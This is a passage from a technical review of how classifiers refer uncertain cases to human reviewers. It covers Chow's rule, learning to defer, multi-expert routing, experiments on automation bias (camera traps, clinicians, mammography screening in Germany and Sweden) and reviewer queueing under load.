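If c is 0.1 and the two errors are equally bad, the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the lower end drops to 0.001. In the running example, about 1 in 940 items the classifier clears is positive, so the average cleared item lies almost exactly at this limit. An organisation with these costs would have reason to send people the more doubtful cleared items. However, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that organisations usually don't know the costs.

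Breast screening shows how much depends on these rules. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, studied "rule-out", in which no radiologist reads the mammograms that a model scores as low-risk. They ran the open-source model Mirai on 114,229 past mammograms from one centre. Doctors had confirmed cancer within a year in 864 cases (0.76%). The study compared two thresholds for scoring a mammogram as low-risk.

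| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms nobody would read | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Recalls of women without cancer avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |

The higher threshold maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common criterion known as Youden's J. This criterion includes a judgement about how bad each type of error is, although Bernstein and colleagues describe the threshold as mathematically optimal. Missing 1% of the cancers gets the same weight as unnecessarily reading 1% of the healthy cases. Since there were 131 healthy cases for every cancer, missing one cancer counts the same as reading 131 mammograms unnecessarily.

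A screening service could put the ratio much higher. Compared with reading everything, a threshold of 0.05 saves about 1,370 readings for each missed cancer that radiologists had caught. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 saves another 44,093 readings but misses another 111 such cancers, about one for every 400 readings saved. A service that considered one missed cancer as bad as 500 extra readings would therefore choose the 0.05 threshold over both reading everything and the 0.20 threshold.

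Bernstein and colleagues chose the lower threshold because they estimated that it would not increase missed cancers overall. The estimate assumes that radiologists reading fewer, more suspicious mammograms would find 30% of the cancers in them that they had previously missed. Some gain is plausible, because people report targets more readily when targets are more common. But the 30% is only an illustration, and the study did not test radiologists on a reduced caseload. If the true figure were 10%, the break-even threshold would be about 0.03 and would spare radiologists only 21% of the caseload. If it were 70%, the break-even threshold would spare them 53%.

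A screening service also could not set a threshold for Mirai's scores by putting its costs into the formula above, because the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Only 2.2% of the mammograms that scored above 0.20 turned out to involve cancer. The scores rank cases by risk, but the service has to choose a threshold from recorded outcomes, as the study did.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, even though a reviewer may be excellent at one kind of case and poor at another. Learning to defer accounts for this by using records of the reviewer's past answers to train a classifier and a referral rule together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the formulation that most later work builds on.

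Each training case consists of the input x, the correct label y and the person's answer m. The classifier h gives an answer h(x). The referral rule r gives 1 if the case should go to the person and 0 if the classifier should keep it. The combined loss is the share of cases that the pair gets wrong:

L(h, r) = average of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The first term counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's mistakes on the cases they receive. A mistake by the classifier on a referred case costs nothing.

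The lowest possible loss comes from referring a case whenever

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x), taken over all classes k

The case goes to the person if their chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely class. The person may have information that the classifier lacks, such as a patient's history, but applying the rule only requires knowing how often the person is right about cases that look like this one.

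If each review also has a cost, the organisation subtracts that cost from the person's chance of being right. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case, and the classifier's confidence is 0.85.

| Cost of a review | Person's accuracy minus the cost | Classifier's confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.85 | Refer |
| 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.85 | Keep |

Referring such cases prevents one error in every 20 reviews. At a cost of 0.02 per review, the organisation would accept up to 50 reviews to prevent one error, so referral is worthwhile. At 0.06 it would accept only about 17, so referral is no longer justified. If the person were right 90% of the time on every kind of case, the result would again be Chow's rule, with c equal to 0.12 at the lower cost and 0.16 at the higher.

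Training the classifier together with the rule that sends cases to a person lets the classifier concentrate on the cases where the person is weak. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a population of two groups and a classifier too simple to handle both. If the person already judges the larger group perfectly, the classifier should learn only the smaller one. A classifier trained alone would be fitted to both groups and might do badly on both.

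### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Neural networks learn by following the slope of a loss, but a count of mistakes has no useful slope. A tiny change to the network's weights usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same until a decision flips, and then it jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute designed to lead to the same decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag give the network one output for each class and an extra one for "refer". A standard function called softmax turns the outputs into positive numbers q that add up to 1. The loss for one training case is

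−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(refer)

If the person answered wrongly, only the first term remains, which is the usual loss for training a classifier. If the person answered correctly, the loss also falls as q(refer) rises. In use, the system chooses the option with the highest output.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that this surrogate is consistent, meaning that a network flexible enough to minimise it fully would reproduce the optimal rule. For the case in the table, without a review cost, such a network's output would be 0.85/1.9, or about 0.45, for the most likely class and 0.90/1.9, or about 0.47, for "refer", so the system would refer the case.

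A simpler method trains the classifier alone, estimates the person's accuracy separately and gives each case to whichever is expected to be more accurate. One test compared this with joint training on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by many online workers. A simulated typical worker was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for the simpler method. But its coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides itself, was only 52%, against 79%. It sent people more than twice as many images to gain about one percentage point, so an organisation short of reviewers might prefer the simpler method.

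Joint training had a clearer advantage when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the other method. In a test on offensive tweets, the two methods did about equally well.

### A perfect pair can be hard to find

The proof of consistency assumes a very flexible network. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite extreme, where the classifier and the referral rule are each limited to one straight boundary through the data. They constructed a problem that some pair of boundaries solves without error, but the existing methods failed to find a good pair.

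They proved that the task is NP-hard. Even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely thought to be intractable. By contrast, when no person is involved and a single straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, linear programming, a standard technique, finds that boundary quickly.

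In the proof, the person answers "negative" to every case. The system therefore answers "positive" only if the referral rule leaves the case to the classifier and the classifier labels it "positive". Training the system means finding two boundaries that mark off regions whose overlap contains exactly the positive cases. Computer scientists had already shown that this problem is hard.

This result concerns the worst case, and real data may be easier. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method for moderately sized datasets, and a new surrogate whose minimum is a perfect pair whenever one exists. They could not determine whether this surrogate was also consistent in the earlier sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presented losses with both properties for a single expert, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and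 Zhong, 2025) did so for several. Both properties concern where the minimum of the loss lies, and because of the hardness result, reaching that minimum can still be impractical.

### Choosing among several reviewers

With several reviewers, the optimal rule sends each case to the classifier or reviewer most likely to be right. Adding a reviewer can't make the best possible system worse, because the rule need not send that reviewer any cases. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *When More Experts Hurt* that this can make the trained system worse.

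The surrogate causes this because it adds a term for every reviewer who was right, which leaves less of the total for the classes. If two classes have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, their outputs settle at about 0.45 and 0.08 with one reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and at 0.085 and 0.015 with ten such reviewers. The smaller gap makes it harder for the classifier to learn which class is right.

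In one experiment, Liu and colleagues simulated reviewers who specialised in different breeds of dog. Going from 4 specialists to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%. The proposed remedy, PiCCE, counts only the highest-scoring correct reviewer in each training case, and it kept the error rate between 41% and 42%. On MiceBone, an image dataset with answers from real people, PiCCE cut the error rate with eight reviewers from 16.7% to 13.4%.

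Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found a flaw in this remedy. When two reviewers are both right, training lowers the score of the one whose score was already lower, so a specialist in rare cases may never receive any. In a simulation built to expose the problem, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other reviewers could also answer. Montreuil and colleagues' system estimates the class probabilities and each reviewer's accuracy separately, then compares them. It chose the specialist 99% of the time.

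On real people's answers to CIFAR-10H, the choice of method mattered much less. The classifier alone was right 89% of the time, the other referral methods between 94.6% and 96.0%, and their system 96.2%, so most of the benefit came from referring cases to people at all.

Separate estimates also return the field to something close to the simple method that Mozannar and Sontag set out to improve. Their objection still applies if the classifier is too limited to learn the whole task, because its training doesn't steer it towards the cases where people do poorly.

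A system can also choose what to show the reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can obtain extra information for a case, such as details of a suspicious payment. This is worthwhile if the expected reduction in the reviewer's errors outweighs the cost of the information. The best reviewer for a case may therefore be someone who would do poorly without it.

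### Where referral rules fail

All these rules compare probabilities, so they go wrong if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the classifier in the worked example reports a confidence of 0.95 on cases it gets right only 85% of the time. It will keep all of them, although the person would have been right on 90%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. This can help if a classifier is overconfident about one class, but setting the thresholds requires labelled data, and a distribution shift can make them obsolete.

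Even a well-calibrated classifier makes some confident errors, and a score threshold won't send these to a person. Each low-scoring case may be too unlikely to be positive to justify a review, but a large number of them will still include some positives. In the mammography study, 49 cancers scored 0.05 or less. Even a threshold of 0.02, which would spare radiologists only a tenth of the caseload, left three cancers unread. Lowering the threshold further means fewer misses but more cases to review. A new kind of fraud that looks exactly like ordinary spending could still score close to zero and fall below any practical threshold, so random audits are still needed.

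Learning to defer also needs records that many organisations lack. Each training case should have both a correct label and the person's own answer, and paying people to judge a whole training set is expensive. In the CIFAR-10H test, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the person would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill the gaps. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a later method that estimates the missing answers during training. Once a referral rule is in use, the gaps become systematic, because people answer only the cases they are sent. The organisation gets no new evidence about how well they would do on the rest.

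A person's accuracy can differ widely between kinds of case, and an average doesn't show this. The simulated worker in the CIFAR-10H test was right on 97.8% of horses but only 91.0% of cats. If the classifier were 93% sure that an image showed a cat, a rule that used the worker's overall accuracy of 95.2% would send the image to the worker, even though the worker was more likely to be wrong.

Combining a classifier with a reviewer can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. In the test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When the simpler method combined the two, the gap rose to 0.45. An organisation therefore can't tell whether the combined system is fair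 by testing its classifier and reviewers separately.

A person's accuracy can also change over time, which is the subject of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). The answers used to train a referral rule may come from people judging ordinary cases. They may answer differently when they know that a machine has passed them a case because its classification was uncertain.

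## How people judge the cases they are sent

Researchers usually test a referral rule on a dataset that people have already labelled. The rule picks some of the items, and the researchers count the recorded labels as the answers reviewers would have given. No one judges a referred case during the test, so this method assumes that people judge referred cases just as they would with no machine present. The few experiments that have tested this assumption suggest that it is wrong, though they differ on how.

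### Camera-trap images with four messages

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label pictures from motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten pictures are empty, because wind or heat sets off the camera. A model classified each picture as empty or containing an animal, and a referral rule picked out the roughly 1% of pictures whose scores fell in an uncertain band. The team estimated that this would cut human work from about 300 hours a month to three.

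The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online to judge 80 of the referred images each, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Each image came with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

People were right on 61.9% of images when told only that the model had deferred, and on 58.4% when told nothing. Across all four messages, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and showing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew the model had deferred expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. This is a guess, because they did not record how long people took.

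The prediction did harm because people relied on it more when it was wrong. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. People had already chosen most of the model's correct answers before seeing them, so there were fewer mistakes for those answers to correct. People also followed the model more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

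Based on these two figures, showing the prediction would help on balance if the model were right on more than about 63% of the referred images. It was right on 50% of the images in the experiment, by design, and on about 58% of all the images it referred. Many referral rules send people easier cases. For example, a bank that refers every payment on which its classifier is less than 90% sure will refer many that the classifier would have got right, so showing the prediction might help there. The break-even point would probably differ between tasks, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to carry over to other datasets or to experts. Two specialists who took the same test both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but their results differed in other respects.

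Even the people who saw no message knew they were working with a model. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting a referral and has no condition in which people worked without a model.

### Shared errors and the cost of hard cases

People and the model tended to fail on the same images. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. An animal that is far away or well camouflaged is hard for anyone to see. Cases in which a classifier has low confidence are therefore often difficult for people too.

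Suppose a classifier decides 80% of cases and gets 97% of those right. People judge the other 20%. Reviewers are normally right 90% of the time, but that figure comes from ordinary cases.

| | Reviewers as accurate as usual (90%) | Reviewers less accurate on hard cases (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the classifier, per 100 cases | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Correct answers from reviewers, per 100 cases | 18.0 | 15.0 |
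| Accuracy of the team | 95.6% | 92.6% |

Whether referral is still worthwhile depends on how well the classifier would have done on the same 20% of cases. If it would have got 70% of them right, its overall accuracy without referral would be 91.6%, and referral would add only one percentage point instead of the four the organisation expected. If it would have got 78% of them right, referral would slightly lower overall accuracy.

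An organisation with past human answers can easily fix part of this problem by measuring reviewers' accuracy only on the cases its rule would have referred. Learning to defer does something similar. But old records can't show how people respond to the referral itself. In this example, a 3.5-point difference like the one Bondi and colleagues found between two messages would change the team's accuracy by 0.7 points. That is much less than the three points lost to the difficulty of the referred cases, but changing a message takes almost no effort.

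### A queue with an unusual mix

Referral also changes how common each kind of case is among those people are sent. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applied three referral methods to chest X-rays. About 3% of the images in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred 10% of all images, they referred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

To find out how the mix affects people, the team asked 226 people to classify 150 referred images of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images, depending on the group.

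| Share of smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People did worst on smooth galaxies when nearly all the galaxies were smooth, and worst on non-smooth galaxies when nearly all were non-smooth. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the groups that saw mostly one type, people who switched answers were more often wrong when they did so after a long run of identical answers, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result.

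Participants got no feedback, which may explain the direction of the effect. The tendency to miss rare targets is stronger when people learn after every image whether they were right. Reviewers of real referrals often get no quick feedback either. In the 10,000-item stream, only 15% of the classifier's flags are correct, so a reviewer who expects about half to be correct may uphold too many. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that referred cases may be unevenly mixed, but did not test whether this helps.

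### Clinicians and a partly silent AI

Each image in the camera-trap experiment raised one question, but doctors often have several questions about one patient, and an AI may answer some and abstain on others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. It has three common causes, each with its own treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these causes, or none.

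Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The results below cover only the conditions the AI got wrong, whether clinicians saw the prediction or the message.

| | Treatment decisions that were correct | Unnecessary treatments, as a share of conditions absent | Missed treatments, as a share of conditions present |
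|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong AI advice | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong advice brought unnecessary treatments back to their normal level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. This rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy might conclude that hiding the advice had restored its doctors' normal judgement. A missed treatment may also do more harm to these patients than an unnecessary one.

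Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. When the AI gave no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. Or the conditions the AI gave predictions for may have come to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. Neither could happen in the camera-trap experiment, where nothing else on the screen could draw attention away when the model gave no prediction. That is probably the main reason the two studies' results differ, but their designs also differed. Bondi and colleagues compared messages within one AI-assisted task, while Jabbour and colleagues compared cases where the AI abstained with cases completed before the AI was introduced. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or practice could also have affected the second comparison.

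Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. This might be because people learn what abstention means. But the study was too small to test the difference, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

The abstention in this study was better than any real system could manage, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A deployed system would have to rely on something like a confidence score, so it would hide many more correct predictions and still show some confident errors. The study is therefore good evidence of how clinicians respond to abstention, but hospitals should not expect a real referral rule to protect clinicians from wrong advice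 so completely.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). It differs from complacency because a person can examine a scan carefully and still let a wrong suggestion change their mind.

The 12-point fall in accuracy among clinicians who saw wrong advice is one example. The EDPS describes another, a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested risk category beside each. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Experiments like these include far more wrong advice than a good classifier would give, so they show how wrong advice affects people's judgments but not how often people will receive it.

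Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate with the help of a tool that condenses hundreds of data fields into a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, often as zero, and the workers saw incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation.

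The fault was not a severe test, because most of the scores were correct or nearly so. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the tool should have calculated, and it was not necessarily wrong about the child. The workers were never meant to follow the score in every case, so they may have departed from it without noticing an error. They were well placed to notice errors, though, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that they already had extensive training and experience in screening calls.

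De-Arteaga and colleagues also discuss the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. They observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the right answer, and algorithm aversion in predicting what people will do, where every method is sometimes wrong. If that is right, automation bias is the more likely problem for people who check scans, posts or payments.

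The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

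The professionals followed both AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Even so, participants discriminated against women when they used the generic AI, whereas they tended to favour women without AI and showed no such preference with the fair AI. People can reject most of a machine's advice and still adopt its bias, so a low rate of agreement does not prove that oversight is working.

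People may resist a wrong answer mainly when they have information or preferences of their own to weigh against it, which could reconcile these results. The hotline workers had the call and the records, and the recruiters and bankers had firm preferences, good or bad, about applicants. The people judging camera-trap images had only a picture they could hardly make out. This explanation is a conjecture, because no study here tested it directly. If it is correct, a moderator who sees only the post the classifier saw is poorly placed to correct it. Access to the account's history or the rest of the conversation might help more than an instruction to think critically.

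### A second look at mammograms in Germany

Researchers have tested similar arrangements in real breast screening. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The PRAIM study, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI, and at least one of the two did so in 260,739 cases.

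The AI tagged the examinations it rated least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their list before opening the images. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these images without help. An alert appeared only if the radiologist judged them unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

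| Safety-net alerts among 260,739 examinations | Number |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw the alert, having found nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman returned for further tests | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

About one in 11 of the alerts radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, and these cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, which may be slightly too strong because the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody will know how many of the women involved had cancer until two to three years of follow-up results are in.

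The normal tag works in the reverse order, because the radiologist sees the AI's result from the start. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. The same bias could cause radiologists to miss cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where the AI had assigned the same tags but nobody saw them, radiologists found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. With so few cancers, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the groups were not randomized. But it is what one would expect if some radiologists read tagged images less carefully.

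Nobody had assigned examinations to the groups, and the radiologists' habits made the groups unequal. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not zoom in on all four images at once, and notes made in one program did not display properly in another when colleagues met to discuss a case. This habit led to 59.4% of examinations in the AI group having a normal tag, against 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues call this reading-behaviour bias and had to change their planned analysis because of it.

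After statistical correction, 6.7 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The correction also reversed the comparison for recalls. Before it, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without (38.4), and afterwards it was slightly lower (37.4 and 38.3). A check with a fake intervention found almost no remaining bias, but conclusions that depend this much on a correction are weaker than those of a randomised trial.

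### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it and what they saw. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, set out the scheme:

| AI score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
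|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Hidden |
| 8–9 | One | Visible |
| 10 | Two | Visible |

For the 1% of women with the highest risk, the default was to recall them unless the radiologist identified an obvious false alarm.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and required 44.2% less reading. The additional detections might only have been small tumours that would never have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

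*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final figures. Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 for those screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its target of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, but did not show that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

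The MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence than a simulation because its radiologists were responding to the AI. The other studies of AI triage that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed were simulations based on past examinations. But the trial tested the marks, the extra time for difficult cases and the second reader for the highest scores together, so it can't show which of them helped radiologists do better. It also can't show whether hiding the marks until after a first reading would have worked even better.

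### What to show reviewers, and when

The PRAIM alert suggests that it is sensible for the reviewer to answer first, and for the interface then to show the machine's answer if it differs and its confidence is high. Reading the case first is probably not enough. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians read about each patient before seeing the AI's predictions, but they did not have to commit to a diagnosis, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The second look need not take much time overall. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, but saw an alert in fewer than 1% of cases. No study here directly compared this order with showing the machine's answer first.

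A referred case differs from a safety-net case because the classifier has no confident answer. The interface should tell the reviewer that the classifier's confidence was low, and should usually hide its best guess unless tests show that the guess helps. If a case raises several questions, hiding only some of the answers is risky. Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians estimate the likelihood of each condition separately, and that didn't prevent the extra missed treatments. An alternative is to hide all the predictions for a patient until the clinician has answered every question, but this is untested.

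The EDPS recommends showing confidence scores. These are useful only if people interpret them correctly, and many classifiers are overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour was most common and its confidence in that claim. The participants had to say whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After each of the 50 trials, they were immediately told whether they had been correct.

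| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for a consistently overconfident or underconfident AI as well as they learned to use a standard one. They had much more trouble learning to use an AI whose confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

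Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence c, the person believes that it has a probability v of being right, where

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w · log[c / (1 − c)]

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b was about 0.60 and w about 0.69, so when the AI reported 50% confidence, people thought it was right about 65% of the time. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v. The shift in w is also proportional to log[c / (1 − c)], so a very confident error changes it most. In the group with reversed confidence, the people who succeeded ended with a negative w. The others stopped trusting high confidence but did not learn to distrust it, and their w fell to about zero.

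Real reviewers are likely to learn more slowly. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time and its confidence was very different for right and wrong answers, so every trial was informative. A fraud analyst also rarely learns the correct answer straight away. A distribution shift can make a learned correction wrong. For example, a new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary spending could create a small group of payments where the classifier is most confident when it is wrong. An organisation should therefore calibrate the scores itself where it has labels, rather than rely on reviewers to adjust for them. It can also use cases with known answers to give reviewers quick feedback. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clear guidance on when to override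 the AI.

Because the effects of a message vary so much between tasks, an organisation should test its own messages. It could assign two messages to referred cases at random and compare misses and false alarms separately. Detecting a difference as large as the one between 58.4% and 61.9% accuracy would require about 3,100 judgements per message, assuming the judgements are independent. With 585 flags a day, reviewers would make enough judgements for both messages in about 11 days, but the organisation would then have to find out which ones were right.

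## Reviewer workload, queues and fatigue

Chow's rule and basic learning to defer both assign a fixed penalty to sending a case for review. In practice, the right penalty depends on how many cases are already waiting and how long the reviewer has been working, so a threshold that suits a quiet morning can send reviewers far too many cases on a busy afternoon.

### Waiting times near full capacity

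Suppose one reviewer clears 60 cases an hour on average. If cases arrive at random and review times also vary randomly, the standard queueing model gives the mean time between a case's arrival and its decision, in hours, as

mean time = 1 / (cases cleared per hour − cases arriving per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time in the system | Mean number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
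| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 59 |

A review takes one minute on average, and the rest of the time a case takes is waiting. Increasing arrivals by 14%, from 50 to 57 an hour, more than triples the total time per case. A reviewer can't save up idle minutes for the next burst of cases, and close to full capacity there is little spare time to clear the backlog a burst leaves behind. At 60 or more arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

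These are long-run averages, and a queue that starts the day empty would need many hours to reach the 20-minute figure. If two such reviewers shared a queue of 114 cases an hour, the average case would be finished about 10 minutes after it arrived, instead of 20.

A distribution shift can use up the spare capacity quickly. Suppose the classifier in the running example refers 4% of its 10,000 daily items over an eight-hour day, which is 50 an hour. A shift that makes it less confident pushes more scores into the referral band. If the share rises to just under 4.6%, the reviewer gets 57 cases an hour. If it rises to 6%, about 120 cases are left over at the end of the day. Referrals therefore rise just as the classifier gets worse at deciding doubtful cases. An organisation that narrows the band to protect its reviewers leaves more of those cases to the classifier.

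### Weighing errors against delay

Lykouris and Weng model this problem in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

In the model, the classifier immediately keeps or removes each post and may also refer it to a reviewer. A wrong decision does harm in every period of the post's lifetime until a reviewer corrects it, so a late review prevents less harm than an early one. Having enough reviewers on average is therefore not sufficient. If posts circulate for an hour and all arrive at night, reviewers who work only during the day will never review one in time.

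The loss from leaving a post unreviewed is

lifetime × the smaller of (expected harm if kept, expected value lost if removed)

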